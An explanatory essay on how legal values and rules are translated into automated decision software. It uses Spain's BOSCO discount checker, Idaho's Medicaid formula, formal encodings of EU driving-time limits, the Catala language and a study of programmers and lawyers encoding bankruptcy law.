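# Encoding legal values into automated decision systems: how legal norms reach the developers who write the software

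## Legal norms, automated decisions and the people who connect them

Public bodies and companies use software to decide who gets a benefit or a permit and who is inspected. Software that makes or shapes a decision about a person is called an automated decision system. The law behind such a decision exists as text in constitutions, statutes, regulations and judgments, and someone has to restate that text as instructions a computer can run. Legislators and lawyers do part of this work, officials do more of it, and software developers finish it, often without meeting the people who wrote the law. Encoding legal values means preserving what a legal order protects, such as equality, privacy and due process (fair procedure), at each of these stages so that the system's decisions respect it.

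### A refused discount, traced back to the constitution

Spain gives poorer households a discount on their electricity bills, the *bono social*. A household applies to its electricity company, which enters the details into BOSCO, a program on the energy ministry's website. BOSCO shows whether the applicant meets the requirements for a "vulnerable consumer". The company passes on the result, and no public employee looks at the case. *Spain*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions, put the number of refusals at more than half a million, though many of them may have been right. It put the discount at 85 euros a year for someone earning under 940 euros a month and 137 euros for someone earning under 470.

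BOSCO, the software that checks eligibility for Spain's electricity discount, apparently rejected some people who qualified. Civio, a Madrid foundation that monitors public institutions, had built an online eligibility checker with Spain's competition regulator, and users reported that the checker found them eligible but the electricity company had turned them down. Civio's *Spanish court rejects opening code for automated public decisions* (2022) lists three ways to qualify: a low income, a minimum pension or a large family. A widow's pension doesn't count as a qualifying pension, because only retirement and permanent-incapacity pensions do, but widows who applied as pensioners were refused even when their income was low enough to qualify. The law grants the discount to anyone who meets any one of the three conditions, and BOSCO seems to have tested only the one the applicant had named.

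Civio asked for the source code, the program text that developers write, but Spain's transparency authority released only the technical specification and the test results. Civio found the fault from those documents alone, so the fault lay in the tool's design and was not just a coding error. After a seven-year dispute, the *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) of the Tribunal Supremo, Spain's supreme court, ordered the government to hand over the code. The judges did not rule on whether BOSCO applies the law correctly, and Civio still did not have the code at the end of 2025, so the diagnosis rests on Civio's reading of the technical documents.

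The judges described the code as an attempted translation of legal provisions into computer language. Those provisions have several levels, and official guidance is the closest to the applicant. MITECO's *Preguntas frecuentes*, the ministry's question-and-answer page, lists the conditions for pensioners who want the larger of two discounts: a household income of at most 8,400 euros a year, a pension at the legal minimum and no more than 500 euros a year from other sources. The next level is a 2017 ministerial order, which prescribes how the company uses the program, including the wording of the results on the screen. BOE's *Real Decreto 897/2017* (2017), the text in Spain's official gazette of the government decree that ranks above the order, ties the income limits to a public index and to family size. Article 45 of the Electricity Sector Act of 2013, which ranks above the decree, creates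 the category of vulnerable consumer and leaves its definition to the government.

The highest norms are articles of the Spanish constitution, which mention neither electricity nor software. Article 103 requires the administration to serve the general interest objectively and in full submission to the law. Article 9.3 prohibits arbitrary use of public power, and Article 106 gives the courts power to review the legality of the administration's actions. A widow who qualifies for the discount but does not get it has a complaint under the constitution, because the administration has failed to apply its own law to her.

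The decree received much more scrutiny than the BOSCO software. Before adopting the decree, the government held a public consultation and obtained opinions from the electricity advisory council, the competition regulator, the data protection agency and the Council of State. Forty days after the decree, the state secretariat for energy put BOSCO into service by resolution. The Tribunal Supremo remarked that Spain has no independent authority to make sure such programs work correctly.

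### Values, rights, principles, rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish several kinds of norm in such a chain. A legal value is a good, such as privacy, that the legal order protects, usually in a constitution or a charter of rights. A fundamental right is a legal value expressed as a claim that a person has against the state, and sometimes against companies. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, for example, gives people a right to good administration, which includes access to their own file. A principle guides the decisions of officials and judges without dictating the outcome. The transparency of public administration is a principle in Spanish law, and judges weigh it against other interests such as security.

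A rule fixes its result in advance. A pensioner with 501 euros of other income is over the 500-euro limit for the larger discount, and deciding this takes no judgement. A standard leaves judgement to whoever applies it. For example, Spanish agencies may withhold public information only where the restriction is "justified and proportionate", and the supreme court needed many pages of reasoning to decide that withholding BOSCO's code was neither.

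The labels are harder to apply in practice. According to the Tribunal Supremo, Article 105(b) of the Spanish constitution, on access to public records, contains both a principle and a right that individuals can enforce, but that right is not a fundamental one because of its position in the constitution. The EU Charter does list access to the EU's own documents among fundamental rights. A developer given only the word "transparency" in a project brief cannot tell which of these is meant, or whether a citizen could go to court over it.

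Rules are the easiest to program. *Programming Languages and Law* (Grimmelmann, 2022) treats the use of rules instead of standards as a condition for putting an area of law into a formal language. That is surely right as a first test, but BOSCO shows the risk of relying on it. The Spanish discount consists almost entirely of rules with numbers in them, and the trouble came from how the rules fitted together. Some of the ordinary words in rules also have open texture, which means that the wording of the rule does not settle how it applies to new cases.

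### Written rules, learned models and the places where law can enter

BOSCO runs rules that people wrote, while other systems learn from records of past cases that a developer supplies. A training procedure adjusts the model's numerical weights until its outputs match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. With written rules, a lawyer can compare a clause of the decree with the lines of code that implement it. This isn't possible with learned weights, because they don't correspond to individual clauses.

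Idaho uses a weighted formula to set how much an adult with a developmental disability can spend on care each year under Medicaid, part of the US system of public health cover. An assessor asks the person questions and types the answers into an Excel spreadsheet, which calculates the budget. In July 2011 the state changed the formula's weights, variables and constant. Many budgets fell, and the notices gave the new amount without an explanation, according to Midpage's summary of the case. When lawyers asked how the state calculated the budgets, officials called the method a trade secret, according to the ACLU, the civil liberties organisation behind the lawsuit. Nobody could have found the weights by reading the law, whether officials or a statistical procedure had chosen them.

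Legal norms can enter a learned system through the choice of data, since the law limits which records an agency may use and past decisions may contain discrimination. They can also enter through the target variable, the quantity that the model learns to predict. Suppose an agency wants a model to pick benefit files for investigation. The law defines fraud as knowingly giving false information, but the agency's records show only which files ended in a repayment. If the developer trains the model on repayments, honest mistakes count as fraud. Legal norms also bear on the threshold, the score above which an investigator opens the file. A lower threshold catches more fraud but exposes more innocent people to an investigation. How many is too many is a legal question, and a developer who sets the threshold at 0.7 decides it even if nobody has raised it.

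The interface and the appeal route matter for both kinds of system. In *Crafting Digital Transparency*, Koulu describes a website for unemployed people in Finland that the employment authority had optimised and tested only for laptops. Jobseekers mostly used phones, on which important content did not open. They left required fields empty and then faced demands to repay benefits. Finland's Chancellor of Justice, who reviews the legality of official conduct, held the authority responsible under the constitutional principle of good administration. The problem arose from the website's design, not from the benefit rules or an algorithm that applied them.

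Once BOSCO has run a check, its results screen shows the electricity company only whether the applicant qualifies, not why. This protects privacy, because the company has no need to know about a customer's disability or history of domestic violence. But Spanish law also requires reasons for administrative decisions, including automated ones, and the ministry gave applicants no separate way to learn them. A refused applicant can complain to the consumer services but has little to put in the complaint. The ministerial order itself prescribes the bare result, so the lawyers who drafted it, not the developers, let privacy crowd out the duty to give reasons.

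### Why a developer needs an answer for every case

A specification states what a program must do, precisely enough for developers to build and test against it. A requirement is a single testable demand within the specification. For example, a tester can check "If other income exceeds 500 euros a year, the pension route fails" by entering incomes of 499, 500 and 501 euros. "The system shall treat applicants fairly" is not a requirement in this sense, because no test could show that the program had failed to meet it.

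Tests of this kind can miss legal errors. The BOSCO tests that Civio obtained checked whether the program matched its functional specification. If the specification leaves out the widow's second route, a program that also leaves it out will pass. To catch the omission, someone who can read both the specification and the decree would have to compare them.

The specification also has to cover every input that can occur, including ones that the drafters of the law did not foresee. Large families qualify for the discount whatever their income, but BOSCO still tried to check their tax records. If they had not consented, it returned the message "Calculation can't be performed". This message marked a case the program could not settle, but under the ministerial order, as the supreme court quoted it, the company must reject an application when the program cannot complete the check. A caseworker handling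 such an application might have noticed that the family's income did not matter.

Judges wait until someone brings a dispute, hear the facts, and can leave the next dispute for another day. When the Tribunal Supremo weighed the state's copyright against Civio's request, it insisted that an agency may not apply a limit on access generically and has to look at the circumstances of the case. A developer, by contrast, must write the program's treatment of an unusual case before one arises, and the program will repeat that treatment each time. The judges noted that this repetition multiplies errors in an automatic program.

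One partial solution, which Grimmelmann mentions, is s(LAW), a programming language that represents ambiguity and official discretion by generating several answers, one for each way of resolving the doubt. This is attractive for giving advice or checking a draft statute. But an electricity bill either includes the discount or does not, so someone still has to choose among the answers or design a way to refer the case to a person who will.

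### Who hands what to whom

The work passes through roughly the following hands. In a small agency one person may do several of these jobs.

| Person | Works from | Hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Legislator | Constitution and political aims | Statute |
| Agency lawyer | Statute | Decree or order with definitions and limits |
| Policy officer | Decree and order | Guidance, forms, a description of what the software is for |
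| Procurement officer | That description | Contract, including terms on access to code and manuals |
| Contractor | Contract | Specification |
| Developer | Specification | Program |
| Tester | Specification and program | Test report for the agency |

Procurement officers are easy to overlook, but the supplier's terms they accept can come close to settling a question of due process. Spain's administration created BOSCO itself, and the supreme court counted that against the state's claim to secrecy, since copyright exists mainly to reward creators in a market. Idaho considered an outside supplier's assessment tool instead. The publisher bars Medicaid recipients from reading the manual that explains how the tool works, and the state asked a court for permission to enforce the ban. A judge found such a policy unconstitutional, as ACLU of Idaho (2023) reported, so the state now has to get the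 manual released or choose another tool.

The lawyers at the top of the table and the developers near the bottom also differ in how they state what they want. Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, observed that legislators, legal scholars and ethicists are skilled at identifying how a system may violate constitutional rights, but cannot always put their expectations "in ways that engineers and designers can operationalize". Rahwan, a computer scientist, did not measure this, but the Idaho litigation fits his observation well. The judge could see that a notice with a bare number on it denied people due process. The state then proposed new notices in 2012 and 2013, and the judge found both inadequate.

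The case ended in a settlement with more concrete terms. National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho* lists among them that participants may copy all their assessment information, including the assessor's scoring book, and that the state will write down what a person must show to get a higher budget for health and safety reasons. A tester could check whether participants can get the scoring book. The settlement also promises notices that "better explain" changes to a budget, but the designer of the notice still has to guess how much explanation is enough.

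The BOSCO case fits Rahwan's observation less well. Any lawyer could have written "Check all three routes before refusing", and any developer could have implemented it, but nobody seems to have written it. This suggests that part of the gap depends on who helps write the specification. Koulu, drawing on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, makes the related point that turning a value into a design constraint takes collaboration between fields, and that designers busy with particular specifications often overlook where a value comes from and how people interpret it.

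Rahwan also describes a gap in the other direction. Engineers cannot always express what their systems do in a form that ethicists and legal theorists can easily understand, which makes it harder to compare a system's behaviour with what people expected of it. In Spain, public authorities now have a duty to explain such systems. The Tribunal Supremo held that they must tell people, in terms they can understand, how the algorithms behind decisions about them work.

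## From a precise rule to a program

The trouble with Spain's electricity discount came from how several numerical rules fitted together, but even a single numerical rule needs interpretation before a computer can apply it. EU law on lorry drivers' hours is a good example because it looks simple. Article 6(1) of *Regulation (EC) No 561/2006* (2006), which is still in force in amended form, limits daily driving time to nine hours and lets a driver extend it to ten hours no more than twice a week.

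A tachograph in the cab records what the driver is doing, and the authorities use software to check the recordings for infringements. Checking them by hand is hardly practical, because two months of recordings form a sequence of 87,840 minutes, each classed as driving, rest or other work (Müller and Joosten, *Model-checking in the Foundations of Algorithmic Law*, 2023). According to Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues in *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025), different authorities buy different private programs for these checks, and programmers often have only the text of the law to work from.

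### Article 6(1) in two lines

A formal language is a notation with exact grammar and meaning, in which a statement has one reading. Guintchev and colleagues wrote Article 6(1) in Gallina, the formal language of the Rocq Prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Their specification has two lines. The first is:

```
Definition article6_1 (w : list time) : bool :=
```

"Definition" introduces a function, a procedure that gives exactly one output for each input, and "article6_1" is the name they chose for it. The brackets contain the input, which they call "w". After the colon comes its type, "list time", meaning a list of durations, here in whole hours. If a driver drove for nine hours in one period and ten in the next, the list begins 9, 10. The output has the type "bool", so it can only be true (the driver complied) or false. The sign ":=" means that the content of the function follows:

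```
is_weeklyDP w ==> all is_leq_10 w && count is_gt_9 w <= 2.
```

The part before the arrow checks that the list has the right form, a sequence of daily driving periods within one week. The arrow "==>" means "if ... then", and "&&" means "and". "all is_leq_10 w" is true when every number in the list is at most ten. "count is_gt_9 w" counts the numbers greater than nine, and "<= 2" requires that there be at most two. The list 9, 10, 9, 10 gives true. The list 10, 10, 10 gives false because it has three long drives. Any list containing an 11 also gives false.

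These two lines contain decisions that the article does not. In logic, an if-then statement, written here with an arrow, counts as true whenever its first part is false, so a list of the wrong form passes the test. Choosing the arrow therefore decides a legal question, namely whether a garbled record should count in the driver's favour. The example uses whole hours for simplicity, and the authors note that minutes would suit the regulation better. With whole hours, someone has to round a drive of nine and a half hours to nine or ten, and only ten uses up an extension.

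The choice of formal language also affects how long an encoded rule is and who can read it. Müller and Joosten considered how to express the neighbouring limit of 56 driving hours a week in linear temporal logic, a notation engineers use to check computer systems. The straightforward formula lists every permitted pattern of driving in a week, and there are more than 10^2784 of them. Gallina can express such a limit in one line, but few lawyers or drivers could read it.

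### What the wording leaves open

The specification starts from a finished list of daily driving periods. Most of the trouble caused by the regulation's wording arises earlier, when someone produces that list from the tachograph record.

The regulation defines daily driving time as the driving between one daily rest and the next, or between a daily rest and a weekly rest. This period can begin on Tuesday afternoon and end on Wednesday morning, so a programmer who adds up the minutes from midnight to midnight gets the wrong total. The definition also fails to cover a single shift between two weekly rests. No daily rest borders such a shift, so on a strict reading there is no daily driving time to limit. The same problem arises on a new driver's first day, because no earlier rest is on record. The legislator's intent in these cases is easy to guess, but the programmer still has to write an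 instruction for them.

"Driving" is also less clear than it looks. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (Joosten and Montoya García, 2024) points out that a driver at a red light is driving at a speed of zero. A related EU regulation deals with short stops by counting a single stationary minute between two minutes of driving as driving, and two stationary minutes in a row as rest. In the paper's hypothetical example, a driver moves for one minute, stops for two and moves for one, and does this 135 times. He has spent nine hours in the cab, but the record shows four and a half hours of driving, so he has not yet broken the separate rule that requires a 45-minute break after four and a half hours.

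Leap seconds also cause a problem for the regulation, which defines a week as the time from 00.00 on Monday to 24.00 on Sunday. Timekeepers can add a second to a day, or remove one, to keep clocks aligned with the earth's rotation. If they removed one on a Sunday, that day would end a second early, and on a literal reading 24.00 would never arrive. A program that waited for it would run on to the following Sunday and produce a week of fourteen days. Nobody would defend this result, and Joosten and Montoya García call the point pedantic.

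Their other leap-second example is harder to dismiss. Tachographs have to record in UTC, the world's standard time, which includes leap seconds. At the time of writing, all of them measured UNIX time, a computer clock that ignores leap seconds, and the two differed by 27 seconds. The software then converts seconds into minutes, generally by labelling each minute with its longest continuous activity. Starting the minute 27 seconds later can change which activity is longest. The authors describe an artificial driving pattern that comes out as five hours of rest on one clock and five hours of driving on the other. Real records differ much less, but the authors still cite a difference of around 8% in recorded driving time.

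Guintchev and colleagues consider another gap the most serious. If a driving period runs from Sunday evening into Monday morning and lasts more than nine hours, it uses up one of a week's two extensions, but the regulation does not specify which week's. By contrast, Article 8(9) allows a weekly rest that falls in two weeks to count in either week, but not both. A lawyer could argue from this that drivers should have the same choice for a long drive, or that the legislator gave them that choice for rests only.

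### One fortnight, two verdicts

Suppose a driver comes off a weekly rest at 06:00 on a Monday and then works the following shifts.

| Driving period | Hours driven | Week, if the start decides | Week, if the end decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Monday | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| First Tuesday | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| First Wednesday | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| First Thursday | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Sunday 19:00 to Monday 06:30 | 10 | **1** | **2** |
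| Second Tuesday | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Second Wednesday | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Second Thursday | 9 | 2 | 2 |

The night shift includes two 45-minute breaks, so she drives for four and a half hours before midnight and five and a half after it. Her day shifts all start at 06:00, which leaves more than eleven hours of rest between shifts. Her weekly rest starts on Thursday evening and lasts over 45 hours. She drives 42.5 hours in the first calendar week and 33.5 in the second, well within the limits of 56 hours for one week and 90 for two.

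Only the extensions are in doubt. If the software assigns a drive to the week in which it starts, the first week has three long drives and she has broken the law. If it assigns the drive to the week in which it ends, each week has two and she has complied.

If an hour of driving moves from the first Tuesday to the second Thursday, the verdicts swap. She is now within the law if the start of a drive determines its week, but breaks it if the end does, because the second week then has three long drives. Neither convention is consistently more lenient, so a software company has no safe choice between them.

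Tachograph programs on the market make different choices on this point and therefore "implement different laws", as Joosten and Montoya García put it. Some let the user set the convention or assign the drives to minimise the fine. Minimising the fine is defensible, because lawyers often resolve doubts about a penalty in favour of the accused, but it is odd to adopt a legal principle through a menu setting. In their own model of the regulation, Müller and Joosten count a long drive at the moment the following rest begins, which puts the Sunday night into the new week.

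Drivers have noticed the problem too. In *Sunday N/Shift and Fixed Working Week / 10hr Drive*, a thread on a British truckers' forum, one view is that a drive of nine and a half hours belongs to the Sunday on which it began and is therefore that week's third extension. A poster who disagrees knows of no guidance from the British enforcement agency or the European Commission. He thinks the extension should belong to the day on which the driver goes past nine hours, which would be a third convention. A driver who sets off at 13:00 on Sunday and takes the same breaks goes past nine hours at 23:30 that day and finishes her tenth hour at 00:30 on Monday. The forum has no legal authority, but the drivers who post there have to obey the rule.

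### Five legal principles

If ordinary language leaves such gaps, legislators could issue the formal version themselves. Guintchev and colleagues compare the two options against five principles of administrative law, using deliberately simplified definitions.

| Principle | Law in natural language | Law in formal language |
|---|---|---|
| Legality: authorities act on the basis of the law | Fits established lawmaking, but leaves open who may choose the meaning that the program applies | Makes faithful software more likely, but fits poorly into existing legal systems |
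| Legal certainty: people can foresee the legal consequences of their actions | The text is public and familiar, but each programmer may read it differently | Has one meaning, which most people cannot work out |
| Non-arbitrariness: decisions have a sufficient basis | A programmer can pick a reading without justifying it | The same input always gives the same output |
| Reasons: the authority explains the legal and factual grounds | Officials can write understandable reasons, which may not match what the program did | Running a program gives no reasons, though a proof can show that it worked as the authority intended |
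| Clarity: ordinary citizens can understand rules and decisions | The rule is easy to read, but the program behind it may be a black box | Most citizens cannot read the rule, and the data behind a decision are hard to retrieve |

The authors do not recommend either option and leave the balance to democratic decision. Their comparison seems mostly fair, but it is too generous to formal language on arbitrariness. They conclude that software with a proven, exact specification is impartial. Such software is consistent, because two drivers with the same record get the same answer. But a specification that always put the Sunday drive in whichever week led to a fine would also be consistent, and it would not be impartial. To avoid arbitrariness, the authority needs a good reason for its choice, which the notation does not supply.

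They are more convincing on reasons, where they distinguish an explanation of how the software works from a justification of a particular decision. The driver in the example might receive a notice that she exceeded the limit in Article 6(1) by extending her driving time three times in one week. The notice would look complete, but it would omit the counting convention that decided her case. Because the convention appears nowhere in the article either, she would not know about it and could not challenge it.

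One compromise is to publish the law as both text and code, but then someone has to decide which version prevails when they differ. Grimmelmann describes this as one of the most vexing problems with "smart contracts", agreements that exist both as executable code and as a summary for human readers.

### What a proof can establish

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program does what its formal specification requires. The proof covers every possible input, while a tester can try only some of them. For example, a tester might run the driving-time program on weeks with one, two and three long drives and miss a fault that occurs only when a drive lasts exactly nine hours. The proof needs a formal specification because a program can't be mathematically proved to satisfy a rule written in English.

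Proofs about programs with thousands of lines are long, and people make mistakes in them too. Researchers therefore use proof assistants such as the Rocq Prover, which check every step. Guintchev and colleagues concede that this only moves the trust from the administrative software to the proof assistant. They think the move is worthwhile because a proof assistant is a fairly small program that changes little, experts have debugged it for decades, and it can check proofs about many other programs. Writing the proof also typically reveals many bugs.

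Such a proof shows that the program matches the specification, not that the specification matches the law. Proving the second would require a formal statement of the law, which would be another translation of the legal text and open to the same doubt. Suppose two companies specify the weekly limit, one by the start of the drive and the other by its end. Both can validly prove their programs correct, but the programs will still give different results for the driver's Sunday night. For the same reason, a proof that BOSCO met its specification would probably not have helped the Spanish widows.

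There is a similar gap between the program and the facts. Joosten and Montoya García illustrate it with an invented traffic rule that lowers the speed limit to 35 kilometres per hour in industrial areas when it rains. Satellite positioning can establish the car's location, and a measuring device its speed. In the formal version, "it rains" is either true or false, but someone still has to decide whether very fine droplets hanging in the air count as rain, and no proof covers that decision.

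Verification is still valuable for a lawyer because, if a verified program gives a legally wrong answer, she can usually examine the specification and the data instead of thousands of lines of code. This only helps if she can read the specification, which is the main argument for programming languages designed around the way statutes work.

### From the British Nationality Act to Catala

*The Legislative Recipe* (Ma and Wilson, 2021) traces the idea of writing law in a logical notation to the American lawyer Layman Allen, who from the 1950s wanted legislators to draft with symbolic logic. One of his examples was the word "unless". "Y, unless x" clearly means that y follows if x is absent, but it may also mean that y does not follow if x is present. Allen counted eight possible readings of one short section of a statute on sales, although courts tended to adopt only one. Ma and Wilson add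 that legislators often choose vague words on purpose, while ambiguity in the structure of a sentence is often accidental. A better notation can help with the accidental ambiguity.

The best-known precursor of today's projects is a 1986 program that worked out whether a person qualified for British nationality. A group that included the logician Robert Kowalski translated the British Nationality Act into Prolog, a language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer derives conclusions from them. The program had trouble with defaults. For example, the act gives abandoned infants the benefit of a presumption that later evidence can overturn. Grimmelmann explains that in classical logic, a conclusion stays valid whatever new information arrives. But in much of the law, a general rule applies only until someone finds an exception.

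*Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language of the same name, developed with lawyers, whose central feature is exceptions. Statutes usually give the general rule first and the exceptions later, sometimes several pages later, while programmers tend to deal with the special cases first. Catala keeps the order of the statute. The code for each paragraph appears directly below the paragraph's text in the same file, so a reader can compare the two.

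Their main example is Section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code. It lets people who sell their main home keep part of the profit free of income tax, generally up to $250,000. In Catala this limit becomes:

```
definition gain_cap equals $250,000
```

The next paragraph of the statute raises the limit to $500,000 for married couples who file a joint tax return, on certain conditions. For example, both spouses must have used the house as their main home for long enough. The programmer gives these conditions a name, "paragraph_A_applies", and writes:

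```
exception definition gain_cap under condition paragraph_A_applies
  consequence equals $500,000
```

(This excerpt omits a line that applies the general limit to the couple's return.) The word "exception" gives the second definition priority over the general one. A couple who meet the conditions and make a $400,000 profit pay no tax on it, while a single seller with the same profit pays tax on $150,000. If the programmer left out the word "exception", both limits would apply to the couple and the program would stop with an error. The paper treats such a conflict as a sign of a programmer's mistake or a serious flaw in the statute.

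Catala also makes explicit some choices that are easy to overlook. It has no built-in "year" because years differ in length. Section 121 requires two years of ownership and use, which the code expresses as 730 days because a tax regulation sets a year at 365 days for this purpose.

Catala would help less with the Sunday night shift, where the problem is a missing definition, not a rule and its exception. A Catala program stops when it needs a value that nobody has defined, so someone might notice the gap. But a yes-or-no condition is false unless a rule makes it true. If the programmer wrote "this drive belongs to this week" as a condition and provided no rule for drives that cross midnight on Sunday, those drives would count in neither week and nobody would see an error.

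### Lawyers and programmers in pairs

To solve such problems, the developers of Catala want a programmer and a lawyer to work through the statute together, with the programmer writing the code and the lawyer checking each step against the text. They do not expect the language to be enough by itself, or lawyers to write Catala on their own.

They contrast this with the usual procedure in French administrations, where the legal department writes a detailed specification in ordinary language and the IT department turns it into code, often without going back to the statute. In interviews at one large administration, programmers and lawyers told Merigoux and colleagues that the specification was often incomplete or ambiguous, so programmers spent hours on the phone with the lawyers. The lawyers also wrote the test cases for the finished program, but tight budgets limited the number and quality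 of the tests.

Pair work also takes time. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reports that Sarah Lawsky, a law professor, and Jonathan Protzenko, who helped create Catala, spent hours debating a fine point of Section 121. Lawsky taught the section every year and had thought she knew it well. They also found that tax law does not specify how to round amounts to whole cents, which a program has to do.

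Four two-hour sessions were enough to encode about 15% of Section 121, including its core rules and most common exceptions. From this, the researchers estimate that a small team could encode the entire Internal Revenue Code in a few years. That is a bold extrapolation from eight hours of work, even though a lawyer on the project considered Section 121 one of the hardest parts of the code.

They also used a proof assistant to verify the most delicate step in translating Catala into ordinary code. The proof does not cover every feature of the language, and the working translator is separate from the version in the proof. They compare the two by eye, since the relevant part is only about a hundred lines long.

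### A test with law students

Pair programming only works if the lawyer can follow the code. Merigoux and colleagues tested whether 18 graduate law students at the Université Panthéon-Sorbonne in Paris could do so. None of the students had programmed before, and a lawyer who was a friend of the project taught their course.

The test took place in a two-hour video conference. The students first heard a 30-minute presentation about Catala's aims, without seeing any code. They then had a 15-minute briefing on the first paragraph of Section 121 and received the matching code. After ten minutes of reading, they answered five questions in their own words: whether they understood the project, could read the code "without getting a headache", understood the code, could connect it to the meaning of the law, and could certify that it did exactly what the law required and nothing more. After a 15-minute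 discussion with the authors, they answered the same questions again.

The authors sorted the answers into positive, negative and mixed. Positive answers increased significantly after the discussion, but many students still declined to certify the code. The authors suggest this was because French students did not know American tax law well enough, and because the word "certify" implied being ready to defend the opinion in court.

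The students were right to be careful, because the authors had planted a bug. They had replaced a "less than or equal to" sign with "greater than or equal to", which turns a maximum into a minimum. In the second round, seven students answered yes to the question about certification, and two of them spotted the bug. The authors find this very encouraging after a two-hour crash course. It is impressive for people who had never seen a program before, but the other five were willing to vouch for the code without noticing the error.

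The authors say that the study lacks scientific rigour. The group was small, the authors graded the answers, and the students worked alone. A student and a programmer working together might have caught the bug by running a simple example. The test gives some support to the claim that lawyers can follow Catala code, but much less to the idea that a lawyer's signature on the code is a reliable check.

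### The missing rule in OpenFisca

A second trial applied Catala to French family benefits, which depend on the number of children, the household's income and where the family lives. The rules come from 27 articles of the Social Security Code and from executive orders. The Catala version is about 1,500 lines long, including the text of the law.

Merigoux and colleagues compared their results with those of the French state's official online simulator and found no differences. The simulator did not cover children in the care of social services, so they turned to its source code. This was available through OpenFisca, an open-source project that expresses tax and benefit rules as code. The family benefits took up 365 lines of Python, a general-purpose programming language.

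They found a rule missing there. Under article L755-12 of the Social Security Code, the income cap for family benefits does not apply to families with one child in France's overseas territories. OpenFisca applied the cap to them anyway. They reported the mistake, and the project corrected it.

Comparing the results had not revealed the error, presumably because no test case involved such a family. The authors found it by reading the code closely after working through the statute article by article. It is hard to say how much Catala helped, since a careful team might have found the same error with pencil and paper. But they needed access to the code, which Civio did not have for BOSCO. In France, public bodies have been expected to publish the source code they use since about 2021, according to Guintchev and colleagues.

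### From research to practice

OpenFisca and Catala belong to a movement called rules as code, whose supporters want governments to publish legislation in a form that computers can run, ideally drafted alongside the text. Agencies and companies would then no longer each have to translate the law into code themselves. If the EU had published such a version of Article 6(1), its drafters would have had to decide which week the Sunday night shift belongs to, and every supplier could have followed that decision.

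Administrations have been slower to adopt the idea than researchers hoped. After the 2021 paper, Catala's developers were in talks with French tax officials and, according to Communications of the ACM, hoped the language would run parts of the income tax calculation within a few years. In 2024, Joosten and Montoya García still described natural language as the most widely accepted form for laws that computers enforce. In March 2025, Guintchev and colleagues mentioned structured languages such as Catala only as a possibility for administrative practice in the near future.

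## An experiment in which programmers and lawyers encoded a statute

Catala's developers pair a programmer with a lawyer because they expect the lawyer to catch misreadings of the statute. Legal scholars often recommend such pairings for government software, but hardly anyone had studied how these teams work. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) observed 15 small teams as they turned part of the US Bankruptcy Code into a website that advises people in debt. Thirteen of the websites gave wrong or incomplete advice, but 20 of the 25 participants were willing to publish theirs.

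### Two beliefs about how to encode law safely

The experiment tested two common beliefs. One is that programmers can safely encode a law if it is determinate, meaning that people can predict its result before an official decides. The other is that a lawyer on the team will prevent errors.

The belief about determinate law owes much to the American law professor Harry Surden, who argued in *The Variable Determinacy Thesis* (2011) that the determinacy of an area of law depends on how many choices officials have. They may have to choose which laws apply, which facts matter, what a word means or how much weight to give to fairness. For most people, income tax leaves officials few such choices because the rules are in one title of the federal code, employers report wages on standard forms, and it is usually clear who counts as a spouse. Free speech cases leave many more, so they are much harder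 to model on a computer.

Surden wrote that determinate areas of law are "more amenable to computation", which is a more careful claim than the belief that grew out of it, that programmers will encode them correctly. He also warned that a naive engineer might encode only the text of the constitution's free speech clause and miss the precedents and policies that decide real cases. Even his tax example needs some caution. Surden notes that the US authorities audit only a little over 1% of returns and seldom challenge a reasonable reading, so tax software may look more accurate than it is.

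### Three debts and one exception

In a US consumer bankruptcy, a court can cancel a person's debts to give them a fresh start. Section 523(a) of the Bankruptcy Code lists debts that the person still owes afterward. Escher and colleagues gave their teams an excerpt covering three of them: debts from fraud or embezzlement, domestic support such as child support, and money owed for education. The court can still cancel educational debts if repayment would impose "undue hardship" on the debtor and the debtor's dependents.

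The researchers chose this excerpt because part of it is determinate and part is not. Courts agree that each debt needs its own assessment, so someone who owes both child support and a student loan must keep paying the child support even if a court discharges the loan. They disagree about what counts as undue hardship. Most federal appeals courts follow the Brunner test, named after a 1987 case, under which the debtor must prove that she could not maintain a "minimal" standard of living while repaying, that this is likely to last for much of the repayment period, and that she has tried in good faith to repay. Courts in the First and Eighth Circuits use a more lenient test that considers all the circumstances.

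The participants were 19 computer scientists and six law students. The computer scientists were advanced students or recent graduates who had worked in industry and had taken no graduate courses in law. The law students were in their second or third year, had worked in legal jobs and had never taken a university course in computer science. Five computer scientists worked alone, eight worked in pairs, and six each worked with a law student.

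Because of the pandemic, the researchers delivered laptops to the participants, who worked together by video call. As a warm-up, each team built a web page that told newcomers to the region whether to wear a coat. The teams then read the excerpt and built a site that asked laypeople about their debts and predicted whether the section applied. They could search the internet. The researchers recorded the screens and conversations and saved a copy of the code every 30 seconds. Afterwards they tested each site with invented debtors who had several kinds of debt.

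### Thirteen wrong answers to a settled question

Only two sites gave correct advice on all three kinds of debt. One came from the nine teams of computer scientists and the other from the six mixed teams.

Several teams thought that people could escape a fraud debt by taking out a student loan. One computer scientist found this odd but concluded "that seems like what it's saying". The teams were probably misled by the word "unless" at the start of the paragraph on educational debts, which a reader can mistake for a condition on the whole list. Other teams believed that anyone who had ever paid child support could not file for bankruptcy. If a user reported owing child support, these teams' sites showed no further questions, so the user might never learn that a court could cancel her student loan.

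The difference between a correct and an incorrect site can be very small. In simplified form, a program that stops at the first "yes" looks like this:

```
if fraud debt: give advice on fraud
else if child support: give advice on child support
else if student loan: give advice on student loans
```

Without the two occurrences of "else", the program would check every debt separately, as the law requires. The faulty version still gives the right advice to anyone with only one kind of debt, so a tester who tests one kind of debt at a time will find nothing wrong.

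These results refute the belief that determinate law is safe to encode, but they are weaker evidence against Surden's own thesis. The rule about separate debts was settled and easy to look up. In the successful team of computer scientists, one partner doubted the other's reading and found the answer on the website of the National Consumer Law Center, a non-profit. The other teams erred because they misread the law or communicated it poorly, not because the law left officials a choice. Because the rule was settled, the researchers could also prove the errors more easily, by comparing each site with an answer that no court disputes.

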